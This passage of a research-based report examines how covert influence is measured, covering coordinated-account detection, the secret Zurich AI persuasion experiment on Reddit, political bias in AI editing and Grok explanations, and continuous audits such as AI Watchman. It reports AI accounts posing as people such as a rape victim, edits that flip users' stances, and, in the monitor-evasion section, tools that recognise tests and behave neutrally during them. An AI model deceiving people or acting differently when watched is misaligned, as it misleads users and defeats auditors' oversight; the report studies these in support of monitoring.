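For 100 accounts among 10,000, this threshold is about 1.01. Detection is easy above it and hard between 0.31 and 1.01. The exhaustive search would succeed from about 0.43 upwards, but it is infeasible to run.

The size of the group matters a great deal, as the table shows for a population of 10,000. The formulas are approximations for large populations and are least accurate for the smallest groups.

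| Coordinating accounts | No reliable test below μ of | Fast tests succeed above μ of |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.81 | 5.26 |
| 50 | 0.47 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 1.01 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 500 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Doubling the group from 100 to 200 accounts roughly quadruples the number of pairs in it and reduces the signal that fast tests need by almost two thirds. With 500 accounts, there is no hard range.

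All of these thresholds are for detecting that a group exists, and naming its members is at least as difficult. Detection is much easier with a list of suspects from a leak or a payment record. Investigators who already had the 100 names could average the scores of all 4,950 pairs. That average has a standard error of 0.014, so a signal of 0.03 would stand out by about two standard errors, whereas a blind search needs a signal of 1.01.

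Combining several types of action should also help. If the group coordinates equally strongly in M types, and the scores for each type are independent, adding the scores multiplies the signal by M but the noise by only √M. Every threshold then falls by a factor of √M. Using all seven types would divide the two thresholds by about 2.6, from 0.31 and 1.01 to 0.12 and 0.38. A group with a μ of 0.5 in each type would then be easy to detect, though it would be hard to detect from any one type alone.

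### What happened with real operations

The 26 datasets contain accounts from known operations and control accounts that had used the same hashtags on the same dates. Each operation had up to seven layers for single types of action and one layer that combined them, for a total of 199 layers across all operations. Iannucci and colleagues used the known members to measure μ in each layer and checked which range it fell into.

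The answer depended heavily on the null model. They tried four, which differ in how much synchrony they attribute to chance.

| Null model | What it assumes about independent accounts | Layers judged easy |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform by type of action | They act at any time while that type of action was in use | 84% |
| Uniform by account | They act at any time during their own active period | 81% |
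| Account activity | They keep to their usual hours | 54% |
| Item virality | They act on an item when other accounts do | 36% |

None of these models is fully correct. The two uniform models don't account for daily routines or breaking news, so ordinary users look synchronised too, and the control accounts had positive average scores in almost every layer. The account-activity model accounts for routines but not for people reacting to the same new post. The item-virality model accounts for such reactions, but coordination can be misclassified as popularity. Many posts and links in the data had only two accounts acting on them. If each acted once, the model's baseline for that item came from those two accounts' own timing, so their timing did not register as unusual. This model measured no signal in half of the layers.

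Analysts who assume a wide range of ordinary behaviour will miss real influence, while those who assume a narrow range will suspect innocent users. The same problem arises with assumptions about the natural speed of opinion change.

Within each null model, though, the boundaries predicted well whether a search would succeed. The eigenvalue method can also identify likely members of a group. The researchers graded its lists with the F1 score, which is 1 if a list contains exactly the operation's accounts and 0 if it contains none of them. In layers judged easy, the median F1 score was between 0.39 and 0.48, and the lists typically included just over a third of the operation's accounts. In hard and impossible layers, the median was at most 0.04.

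The best results came from reposts of the same post under the uniform-by-account model, with a median of 0.62. The best of 20 earlier methods scored 0.39 on the same operations. However, the new method was given the number of the operation's accounts in each layer, which a real investigator would not know. The earlier tests also used the known answer, but in a different way, so the comparison is not exact.

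The researchers used a program to remove weakly connected accounts until it reached the densest group, then checked whether that group was denser than those found after shuffling the scores. Counting each layer once for each null model, there were 81 cases in which detection should have been impossible according to theory. The program found a significantly dense group in 77 of them, but only 19 of those groups contained more of the operation's accounts than a random selection would have. An investigator who relied only on the significance test would have reported a coordinated network in nearly every case and usually accused the wrong people.

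Combining the seven types of action helped less than the formula predicts. Depending on the null model, 18 to 23 of the 26 operations were easy to detect in the combined network, but all of those were already easy to detect in at least one layer alone. One reason is that the formula assumes every pair of accounts can be compared on all seven types, but the average pair had acted on the same items in only 1.34 of them. The other reason is that members of an operation did different things. If some accounts repost together and others share links together, adding up the scores dilutes the strongest signal with weaker ones.

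The combined networks also contained many dense groups of ordinary users. Enthusiasts who post about the same subject all day can look more coordinated than an operation's paid members. Only 4 to 22 per cent of the accounts on a typical list belonged to the operation, and the listed accounts' average score was 1.5 to 3.8 times that of the operation's members.

Part of the method's success may come from how the datasets were built. The uniform models were the least realistic but recovered the operations best, which made Iannucci and colleagues suspicious. The control sample included at most 100 posts per account, from the dates of the operation, while the operations' accounts had longer records. A model that spreads each account's actions evenly over its active period therefore assigns the same coincidence a much lower probability for two members of an operation than for two controls. All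 26 operations had also been caught already, so any that were harder to find are missing from the test.

The mathematics also treats each pair's score as independent, although pairs that share an account are related, and it assumes one uniform group when real operations may have several. None of the four null models allows for both personal routines and viral posts. The method uses only timing, so it would miss accounts that share an unusual selection of links at ordinary times.

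Coordinated accounts may share traits other than timing. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) represents each account's history as a string of symbols for posts, reposts, replies and pauses, and measures how much each stretch differs from what came before. Accounts in the same campaign tended to change their behaviour in similar ways. But some campaigns, including one from Venezuela and one from Uganda, differed only slightly from ordinary accounts, perhaps because some campaigns employ people instead of software. The paper's detector also has to learn from operations that others have already identified.

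### A conspiracy that disappeared

A dispute over whether governments help one another with propaganda shows most clearly why control accounts are valuable. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, studied accounts that Twitter had linked to state-backed organisations. They reported deliberate, strategic interaction among 13 states, including between Cuba and Venezuela and between Russia and Iran.

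Their evidence came from who interacted with whom. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, asked whether ordinary users discussing the same subjects at the same time would have shown the same pattern. They examined 26 campaigns from 16 countries, each with its own control accounts. For reposts and replies, they gave every account a suspicion score towards each other state:

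suspicion = (share of the account's interactions that went to that state's accounts) × (those interactions / number of posts by that state's accounts)

An account that directed five of its ten reposts to a campaign with 100 posts would score 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.025. The formula gives more weight to a quiet account that engages with a small campaign than to a busy one that engages with a large campaign, because a busy account is more likely to engage with a large campaign by chance. The researchers also compared accounts from different states in five ways: the posts they reposted, the links they shared, the hashtags they used, their wording, and whether they reposted the same source within ten seconds.

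Comparison with control accounts gave no evidence that the states were working together. The state-backed accounts scored higher than the controls in only nine of 197 tests, and the smallest p-value among those nine was 0.39. Some states had seemed to be cooperating because accounts run from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates interacted a good deal with Qatari ones, as did Iranian accounts with Cuban ones, and Russia, China and Iran used much of the same material. When compared with the controls, the interactions between Egypt, the Emirates and Qatar had p-values of 0.49 for reposts and 0.44 for replies.

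Governments may still cooperate in some cases. The tests compared whole populations of accounts, so they might have missed a handful of people colluding across a border. Pantè and colleagues also acknowledge that choosing controls by hashtag can produce a control group whose conversation is broader or narrower than the campaign's. But the earlier claim rested on a pattern that ordinary users also produced, so it no longer has much support.

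### Whether coordinated accounts spread anything

Even a correctly identified network may have had no audience. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, measured how far coordinated accounts helped to spread posts. Their first dataset covers the month before the 2019 British general election. They reconstructed the path each post took from one user to the next and counted how many other users had picked it up directly from a coordinated account. They then calculated the highest count the same number of accounts could have achieved from the best possible positions in that chain:

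efficiency = users reached directly / most users that many accounts could have reached directly

Efficiency was often around 10 per cent in large chains with many coordinated accounts, and was high mainly in small chains with few.

State-backed operations looked more effective. Di Marco and colleagues did not have the true paths that messages took, so they simulated how a message would spread if every operation account started it and each repost link passed it on with a probability of 0.3. For comparison, they started the same number of messages from accounts at the core of the network. The operation accounts did better than the core accounts in most of the Iranian operations and in those from Ecuador and Cuba, but generally did worse in the Russian, Chinese and Thai operations. The number of accounts explained little of the difference, which suggests that their position in the network mattered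 more.

These comparisons need caution. In the British data, an algorithm labelled accounts as coordinated because they behaved alike, a method that cannot separate fake accounts from party activists. Each state-backed network contains only the operation's own accounts and a sample of users interested in the same subjects, so an account that is well placed in the network may not be well placed on Twitter as a whole. In the Emirati network, 37 per cent of accounts belonged to the operation.

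A repost doesn't necessarily mean that someone has changed their mind, because people repost what they already believe and sometimes what they want to mock. Eady and colleagues found that posts from the Russian operation of 2016 reached many feeds without measurably changing attitudes.

### Thirty-four accounts on a debating forum

Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran almost the opposite kind of operation on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The operation had few accounts, and they worked separately, but it did record people changing their minds. If a reply changes the poster's view, even partly, the poster awards its author a symbol called a delta.

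Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers had language models write replies, which they posted from accounts that appeared to belong to people. According to *Can AI Change Your View?*, their draft summary, the system produced 16 possible replies to each post, and another model picked the most persuasive. For some posts, the system also had guesses about the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their earlier comments. A researcher checked every reply before it was posted.

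Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reports that the researchers tried to launch 34 accounts. Within two weeks, shadow bans, which hide an account's posts from everyone else, caught 21 of them. The other 13 together wrote about 10 to 15 of the forum's roughly 7,000 daily posts, about 0.2 per cent.

The forum's moderators learned of the experiment when the researchers wrote to them on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators told the public on 26 April. The researchers say that no user had suggested that AI was writing the comments. A Reddit spokesperson said the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure (Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*), but its chief legal officer said it had not known about the experiment (404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands'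 Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Reddit could evidently remove suspicious accounts one by one without discovering that they belonged to a single project. How long an outsider would have taken to make that connection is unknown, because the researchers disclosed the experiment themselves.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes an experiment on a forum that bans undisclosed AI comments. Nobody had agreed to take part. Some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The university formally warned the project's leader, and the researchers decided not to publish.

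Their draft gives results for 478 posts. Replies that used the poster's personal details earned a delta 18 per cent of the time, and replies without them 17 per cent. Replies from a model trained to imitate successful comments on the forum earned one 9 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for ordinary users. These rates are uncertain because the researchers left out more than half of the 1,061 posts the accounts had replied to. Those posts had been deleted, and people who enjoyed the exchange may have been less likely to delete theirs. A delta also records only what someone acknowledged in public that day, and the forum's members arrive willing to be persuaded.

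If the three versions of the system replied to similar numbers of posts, the 478 replies received about 70 deltas. A poll of the forum's 3.8 million members could not have detected 70 changes of mind, and many of those changes would have cancelled out in the average, as with the covert chatbot.

### What the released comments show

After the disclosure, Reddit allowed the moderators to publish an archive of the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the archive's 1,532 comments, posted by 33 accounts in 1,515 different threads. At most 17 threads therefore contained more than one of the comments.

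That is almost no material for a coordination network built from shared threads. The 33 accounts form 528 pairs. Even if each of the 17 extra comments brought a different pair together, and each of those pairs got 3.62, the highest score that one shared item can give, the average over all pairs would be only 0.12. For 33 accounts in a population of just 10,000, the formula puts the limit for any reliable test at about 0.60. The comparison is rough, because the limit assumes that every pair can be tested, but the gap is wide. One operator ran all the accounts for a single purpose, but the accounts had no need to support one another, since each reply was meant to persuade the person who had started the thread.

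The text of the comments contains more clues. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the comments and found that 43 per cent included a first-person claim to an identity, such as a profession or an experience of abuse. Three-quarters cited outside sources such as laws or research, 65 per cent appealed to personal experience, and 93 per cent contained open disagreement. Earlier studies of the forum found that most arguments by human users made no claim to authority. Those studies used different threads, so the topics may explain some of the difference.

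A pattern of this kind might help to pick out suspicious comments, but the rarity of AI comments makes that harder. Suppose a test recognised 90 per cent of the AI comments and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the human ones. On a normal day it would flag about 11 AI comments and 70 human ones, so people would have written roughly six out of seven of the flagged comments. Jaidka and Ahmed could describe the pattern because they knew from the start which comments the AI had written.

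### Influence without a network

A coordination network provides information only about accounts. Recovering every member of an operation would show that someone had organised the accounts, but not who had done so or whether the accounts were fake, since fans and campaign volunteers also organise. For the 26 operations, the attribution came from Twitter's own investigations. The network also would not show whether anyone had changed their mind. To determine that, investigators still need to compare people who were exposed to the operation with similar people who were not.

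Investigators learn even less about opinion when they find no coordinated accounts. X's feed algorithm moved political views without any fake accounts, and a slanted chatbot would reach its users through private chats, without any coordination between accounts. Both could shift the opinions of millions of people who have real accounts and don't know one another.

If those people had all absorbed the same view from the same product, they might eventually post alike, and a clustering algorithm could group them. But the control accounts would probably belong to people who used the product too, so a careful analyst would treat the similarity as ordinary behaviour and subtract it.

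## AI editing of posts: a small bias that adds up, and how to monitor its source

People who have never met can also start to post alike because the same software edits their words. Several platforms have built language models into the places where users write and read. For more than two years, until 2026, LinkedIn offered a button to improve draft posts. If such a tool slightly favors one side, it changes what genuine users seem to think, and their readers respond to the edited version.

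In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Stratis Tsirtsis and colleagues measured this lean in nine language models, then calculated how it could affect opinions across a network of people.

### What the models did to the posts

The researchers gave nine models human-written texts on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, nuclear energy and atheism. They told the models to improve old Twitter posts and turn one-sentence arguments into new posts, while keeping the user's voice and meaning. Anyone can download eight of the models, and the ninth was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

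To measure stance, the researchers used classifiers that turn a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Each classifier compares a post's embedding with the averages for texts that people had labelled as for or against, and gives a score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The researchers combined five classifiers, which together put 87 per cent of the Twitter posts and 90 per cent of the arguments on the same side as the human labels. The bias of an edit is then

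bias = score of the edited post − score of the original

If there are equal numbers of posts on each side, an even-handed editor's biases should average about zero. The average for Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, was clearly different from zero on all six topics in the Twitter data, leaning against atheism and in favour of the other five. Models from other companies mostly leaned the same way, perhaps because their training data overlap. According to the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*, they favoured gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and pushed against atheism and the death penalty.

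These averages exclude edits that moved a post across the midpoint, on the grounds that few people would publish the opposite of what they meant. Such reversals were common and mostly went in one direction. The table shows the percentage of posts on each side that two of the models reversed, according to the classifiers.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against to for | Gemma 3 12B: for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for to against |
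|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Climate change | 56.7 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 0.6 |
| Gun control | 31.6 | 0.2 | 20.8 | 0.6 |
| Death penalty | 0.3 | 21.8 | 1.6 | 11.2 |
| Atheism | 1.3 | 19.3 | 3.6 | 1.5 |

One user asked whether the country was desperate enough to consider a woman over 60 for president, and the AI edited the post to celebrate the experience such a candidate would bring. Other reversals came from sarcasm. For example, the AI turned a post mocking alarm about cracking ice, with a "climate change hoax" hashtag, into a call for climate action.

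The scores measure how confidently a classifier recognises a stance, not how strongly the writer holds it. A post that only hints at a view gets a middling score, so an edit that states the view plainly will move the score even if the opinion is no stronger. But plainer writing should push posts on both sides towards the extremes, whereas these edits moved the average in one direction. The bias also shifted as expected when the researchers told Gemma to support conservative or liberal views.

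Asking the models for their opinions would have been a poor way to detect their editing bias, because the correlation between the two across models and topics was only 0.41. On atheism, the models tended to write favourable statements when asked directly, but their edits made other people's posts less favourable to it.

Users seldom correct a biased edit. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political issues and then revised AI versions as needed to reflect their views. They changed the AI text only 23 per cent of the time and preferred it to their own in 63 per cent of cases. Readers who did not know about the AI rated the writers' opinions as 4.5 points more extreme, on a 100-point scale, in the AI versions. Neither warning writers about this nor telling the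 model to preserve their stance made a reliable difference.

If both sides became more extreme, the population's average would not necessarily move. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found instead that heavy use of AI led to nearly 70 per cent more essays that took no side. It also found that models changed the meaning of essays even when asked only to correct the grammar. The effect of AI editing on stance therefore seems to vary with the task, and Tsirtsis and colleagues' results may not apply to every writing tool.

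### How one nudge becomes several

To estimate the effect on a population, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a model of social influence that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Everyone starts with an initial opinion between 0 and 1. In each round, they form a new opinion from that starting point and from the posts they see:

new opinion = λ × (initial opinion) + (1 − λ) × (average of the posts they see)

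The weight λ measures stubbornness. Someone with a λ of 1 never moves, and someone with a λ close to 0 mostly follows the people around them. Without AI, each post simply expresses its writer's current opinion. With AI,

edited post = m × (writer's opinion) + (1 − m) × ν

Here m is the share of the original opinion that remains after editing, and ν is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion that editing leaves unchanged.

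Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, ν is 0.8 and m is 0.95. The first edit turns 0.5 into 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.515, a change of 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. If λ is 0.3, readers move seven tenths of the way towards what they see and end the round at 0.5105. Their next posts start from there, and editing raises them to 0.525. By the end of the second round, opinion is at about 0.517. It keeps rising by smaller and smaller amounts until the pull of people's initial opinions balances the pull of the edits. The total is

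final shift = 1.5 points × (1 − λ) / (1 − m × (1 − λ))

With a λ of 0.3, the final shift is 1.5 × 0.7 / 0.335, or 3.1 points, about twice the effect of one edit. With a λ of 0.1, it is 9.3 points, about six times the effect of one edit. The AI acts like an extra acquaintance who influences everyone a little and never changes their mind.

The network can also dampen the bias. In this example, the final shift is smaller than a single edit whenever λ is above about 0.49, and at 0.6 it is one point. The paper tries a range of values for λ but doesn't estimate it for any real population. Kiley and Vaisey found that most people's survey answers return to a settled disposition, which suggests that λ may be fairly high on many questions. It may be lower for gay rights, where people did change their minds for good.

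The result also depends on the assumptions that people's initial opinions never stop influencing them, no outside news arrives, and readers take an edited post as the writer's real view. In the uniform example, everyone also uses the same tool for every post. If only 60 per cent of people used it, evenly spread through the network, the final shifts would be 2.0 and 6.4 points.

The model also leaves out any effect on the writer, who may come to believe the edited version. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports such an effect in an experiment with 1,506 people. Those who wrote about social media with a biased assistant shifted towards its position, both in their text and in a later survey. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* describes two further experiments, with 2,582 people,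 in which biased suggestions had the same effect and most participants did not notice. One of the researchers, Mor Naaman, told Scientific American that warning people before or after they wrote did not help. The researchers biased their assistants on purpose, so an ordinary model's lean probably affects its users less.

### Simulations, and a shift that polls might never reveal

The uniform example treats everyone as identical. For a more realistic test, Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated opinions on a real network of 81,306 Twitter users and about 1.8 million follower links. They assigned initial opinions at random and replaced the straight-line formula with their measurements of Gemma's edits. In the main simulations, 60 per cent of users had the AI edit everything they posted.

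Average opinion moved in the direction of the AI's bias, and moved further as more people used the tool. On abortion, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the average effect of a single round of editing. The shift was largest when people were not very stubborn, opinion was almost evenly split, and the AI favoured the smaller side. Networks from Facebook and Google Plus gave similar results. The shift was larger in a version where people with strong opinions used the AI less.

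The network was real, but the opinions and the process of influence were simulated, so these results show what could happen under the model's rules. They also can't be used to estimate how quickly opinions would shift, because a round has no fixed length. Most of the shift in the uniform example would happen within months if each round lasts a week, but would take several years if each round lasts half a year.

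The slower case would be very hard to detect in polls. Unlike a steady push, which eventually exceeds natural opinion change, a push that levels off may never do so. Suppose opinion also wanders by half a point a month, as in the constructed polling example. Even with perfect polls and a known start date, the 3.1-point shift would never exceed about one standard error. The 9.3-point shift would peak at about 1.9 standard errors after four years, just short of the usual threshold, and then become harder to detect.

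Nobody in the model is running a campaign. The company may not know that its tool is biased, and the users are real people who each chose to accept the edit. Unlike in the case of "delve", there might also be no distinctive vocabulary to count. Comparing the users of rival products would not help much if the products are biased in the same direction, because subtracting one group's change from the other's would remove most of the effect.

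A company could also produce such a drift deliberately. Adding one sentence about supporting conservative views weakened Gemma's bias on abortion, and stronger wording reversed it. The edited posts would look similar to the public whether the bias came from an accident of training or from an instruction, so any evidence of intent has to come from the tool and the people who run it.

### Tracing a bias in Grok to one instruction

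Testing the tool has a large advantage over polling the public, because researchers can submit the same post with and without a suspect instruction and compare the results. Testing also needs a much smaller sample. If the scores of individual edits have a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting a 1.5-point difference in average lean takes about 1,600 edits with the instruction and 1,600 without it. Detecting a change of that size in public support would take two polls of more than 17,000 people each.

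Tsirtsis and colleagues carried out such a test on "Explain this post", a feature on X that uses the company's language model, Grok, to give readers background on a post. The researchers selected 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, each from a different account. They sent each post to Grok five times with the feature's own instructions, which X had published. Every reply contained three claims, for a total of 1,170, and another language model classified each claim as for abortion, against it or neutral.

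Of Grok's claims about pro-choice posts, 35 per cent supported the post and 10 per cent opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post and 4 per cent opposed it. After allowing for repeated tests of the same posts, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (95 per cent interval, 9 to 38).

This gap alone could have an innocent explanation, since the pro-life posts might have contained more statements that Grok could support with facts. To test this, the researchers kept the posts the same and removed, one at a time, the four guidelines in X's instructions on what makes a good explanation. Only the guideline asking for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" made a clear difference. It added about 20 of the 24 points, and without it the remaining bias was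 too small to distinguish from chance.

The guideline doesn't mention abortion, and it instructs Grok to remain objective. Whoever wrote it may have had no view on abortion or no idea that it would have this effect. The audit therefore established the cause of the bias but not a motive. It also covered only one topic and used posts from 2016. The researchers rebuilt the feature from X's published instructions, so their version may not match what X's users get.

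### AI Watchman and the case for continuous monitoring

A single audit shows how a tool behaves on the day of the test. AI Watchman, which Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeats the test automatically. It covers 421 topics, mostly taken from the Pew Research Center's list of research subjects, with 20 more that Chinese censors often target. For each topic, it asks language models to repeat the text of up to ten Wikipedia pages and records whether they refuse. In 2025 it queried GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek every two weeks, and OpenAI's separate content filter weekly. By August 2026, its creators described the whole system as weekly.

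Most requests succeeded, with refusal rates between 1.2 per cent for GPT-5 and 3.9 per cent for GPT-4.1. But refusal rates on some topics changed suddenly, and no company had announced the changes. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 per cent, while GPT-5's did not rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20 per cent as Texas legislators debated a bill against abortion pills.

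Each topic had about ten pages, so these jumps involved only a few pages, and AI Watchman had requested each page just once per round. The researchers therefore checked GPT-4.1, whose abortion refusals had also risen, by repeating some requests 100 times. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular rounds. At a refusal rate of 75 per cent, a single request still has a one in four chance of getting through, so one request per round is not enough. With 20 requests, the standard error of the measured rate would be about ten percentage points.

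The checks indicate that GPT-4.1's handling of abortion probably did change. They do not show that the Texas bill caused the change, or even that anyone at OpenAI decided on it. The researchers looked for a matching news event after seeing the jump, and they would probably have found one in any month because Israel and abortion are in the news so often. Some jumps will also occur by chance when hundreds of topics are tracked in several models.

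Refusals are also an incomplete measure of influence. In February 2025, DeepSeek refused to repeat Wikipedia's page on Taiwan in English. By April, it was replying that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. That reply is more likely to influence a reader than a refusal, but AI Watchman's refusal rate does not count it. To follow opinion drift, a monitor would have to score the stance of answers and edits, as the Oxford study did. Edits are easier to judge because they can be compared with the user's draft. People disagree about what a neutral answer to an open question would be, so a monitor can show that an answer has changed but not that it has become biased.

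Danaé Metaxa, one of AI Watchman's creators, and Alex Engler argue more broadly in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (2026) that occasional audits cannot keep up with systems whose answers change without notice, vary between users and usually leave no public record. Researchers cannot find out what a chatbot told voters last spring by querying it now. Similarly, now that LinkedIn has withdrawn its editing button, outsiders can no longer test which way its edits leaned.

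An earlier project supports the point about unannounced changes but also shows how hard they are to interpret. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024 and found several abrupt, lasting changes in the answers. A model update explained one of them, on 2 October. Another, on 3 September, affected models from both OpenAI and Anthropic and remains unexplained. Because rival companies' models changed on the same day, the cause may have been a change in the researchers' own set-up. The differences in the answers were also often trivial, such as a new way of declining to predict the election result.

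Cost is the most immediate obstacle. Dai and colleagues estimated that weekly monitoring of DeepSeek and the two OpenAI models would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 a year. Metaxa and Engler recommend asking each question 15 to 25 times, which would raise the annual cost to between $168,000 and $358,000. Most of the expense comes from making the models repeat long articles. Editing 1,600 short posts would cost a few dollars at the prices AI Watchman paid, so a monitor designed to track stance could be much cheaper.

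### How a slant could escape the monitor

A monitor with a blank account sees the answers a new user would get, but many users have a history with their chatbots. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT's answers varied with a user's custom instructions and with what the system had stored about them. In Cen and colleagues' study, the models' answers changed when the question began with a statement such as "I am a Democrat".

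One response is to give the monitor many identities. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes artificial users, each with an age, a home city and one of nine political types. Covering every combination of just three of their traits (political type, age group and gender) on AI Watchman's 421 topics, with 20 repeats, would take about 909,000 queries a round. A random sample would be enough to estimate the average lean but could miss a slant aimed at a small group. If the slant reached one user in 50, only about two of 100 artificial users would encounter it. Analysts would also need to examine groups separately, because a chatbot that argued against everyone's existing views might look balanced on average.

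Tests can also fail because the tool behaves differently during them. AI Watchman would be easy for a company to recognise, since it sends the same 3,121 pages after the same request, through a channel meant for software developers. A company could give those requests a neutral version. A model might also respond differently to questions that resemble a test, without anyone at the company having arranged it. If recognised tests always get neutral treatment,

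measured lean = (1 − share of tests recognised) × true lean

When the tool recognises 80 per cent of tests, a lean of 1.5 points appears as 0.3 points, and detecting it takes 25 times as many edits. That would still be feasible, but if the tool recognises every test, no number of tests will reveal the lean. Monitors can make tests harder to recognise by using ordinary accounts, fresh questions and real people's drafts, but they cannot know how many the tool still recognises.

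Outsiders can't query some systems, such as an internal assistant at a finance ministry or a court, which might influence only a few hundred people, all of them important. Other systems, such as the models that rank posts in X's feed, produce no text to score. Metaxa and Engler point out that even where a public version exists, filters and other software around the model can change its answers, so a test of the model alone may not match what users see. They also expect some companies to threaten researchers with legal action, as social media companies have done, and want legislators to protect this kind of work.

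### The records that developers would have to provide

The most basic requirement is a dated archive of every version the public used, including the model, its hidden instructions and its filters. Approved researchers would need to be able to run the old versions, so that they could test the tool as it was in 2026 if someone became suspicious in 2028. The archive should also record how many users in each region got each version, including versions the company tested on only a few people. Pollsters would then have the start dates and unexposed comparison groups they usually lack.

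To find out whether tests are representative, researchers also need a random sample of real use, which for an editing tool means users' drafts and the edited versions. Researchers could resubmit the drafts to the same version of the tool through ordinary accounts and compare the results. If the users' original edits leaned further than the new ones, the tool was treating tests differently or personalising its edits. Because drafts can be private, the company might run the researchers' scoring program on its own computers and release only the averages, while an independent inspector checks that it used a genuine sample.

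A company under suspicion could alter its records. To guard against this, it could deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's records with an outside body. Records altered later would no longer match their fingerprint. This would not reveal records that were false from the start, so inspectors would also need to make unannounced checks of the running system.

None of these records would show why someone changed an instruction. To find out, investigators would need the internal proposal, the test results the company saw and the name of whoever approved the change. If staff had known a guideline would tilt answers on abortion and kept it for that reason, the case would look much more like country B than like an accident.

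European law does not clearly require any of this. Tsirtsis and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act classifies systems as high-risk if their makers intend them to influence votes, which leaves out unintended drift. It is also unclear whether a court would count biased editing among the systemic risks that approved researchers may study under the Digital Services Act.

Companies also have a commercial reason to leave a lean in place. Röttger and colleagues generated several versions of each paragraph and chose the one they predicted would stay closest to the writer's own stance. This cut the added extremity by more than half. But writers then preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in only 49 per cent of cases, down from 59 per cent, because the less distorted versions also made them sound less clear and confident.

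## Economics courses for US judges: a shift in elite opinion measured decades later

Opinion drift among officials is hard to measure with polls. Pollsters seldom question officials, who tend to guard their answers, and there are too few officials to detect small effects. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, counted 177 active judges on the US courts of appeals. If half of them used an AI research tool, half did not, and all answered a survey, researchers could reliably detect a difference between the halves as small as about 0.43 SD. That would fall to 0.18 SD if the judges had answered the same questions beforehand and the two sets of answers correlated at 0.9. Even the smaller figure exceeds the 0.12 SD effect of turning on X's feed algorithm.

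But judges leave a public record of votes and written opinions. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024) used that record to measure how an economics course changed federal judges.

### Two weeks by the beach

In 1976 the legal scholar Henry Manne opened the Economics Institute for Federal Judges at a research centre in Miami. It taught law and economics, which assesses legal rules by their costs, benefits and effects on incentives. The course lasted two to three weeks, with classes sometimes running from nine in the morning until ten at night. Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson were among the lecturers. The institute held the course once or twice a year until 1998, and 40 per cent of federal judges had attended by 1990.

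Business foundations and corporations, including Exxon, Ford and General Electric, provided much of the money. Manne wrote to 11 large companies, stressing what the course might mean for antitrust law, and within weeks each had sent $10,000. The centre paid for the judges' stay at a beachside hotel and invited their families.

The programme was public. Its organisers published annual reports, and in 1980 the Washington Post reported that the corporate donors almost always had a case before some federal judge. So it was not a covert coordinated shift, but it shows what measuring one among elites would require. The teaching was more balanced than the list of donors suggests, though George Priest, a regular instructor, observed that the liberal economists were assigned subjects in which their politics hardly mattered. Judges appointed by both parties praised the course. One of them, Robert Carter,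 called himself a social progressive and considered the economists' views on race "Neanderthal", yet credited Manne with teaching him to weigh the cost of a social good against the gain.

### Comparing judges who attended in different years

In a hand-coded sample of appeals decisions, the share of conservative votes rose by about 20 percentage points between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. That trend alone does not show what the course contributed, because over the same period presidents appointed new judges, economics spread through the law schools, and conservative lawyers built networks such as the Federalist Society.

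Ash and colleagues separated the course from these influences by following individual judges:

outcome = judge's usual level + level for that court in that year + γ × (1 after attending, 0 before) + chance

The first term removes lasting differences between judges, and the second removes anything that affected a whole court in the same year, such as a new law, which leaves γ, the effect of attending. Suppose a judge votes against regulators in 40 per cent of cases before the course and 60 per cent afterwards, while colleagues on the same court who attended in other years go from 40 to 44 per cent. The estimate of γ is 20 − 4, or 16 percentage points.

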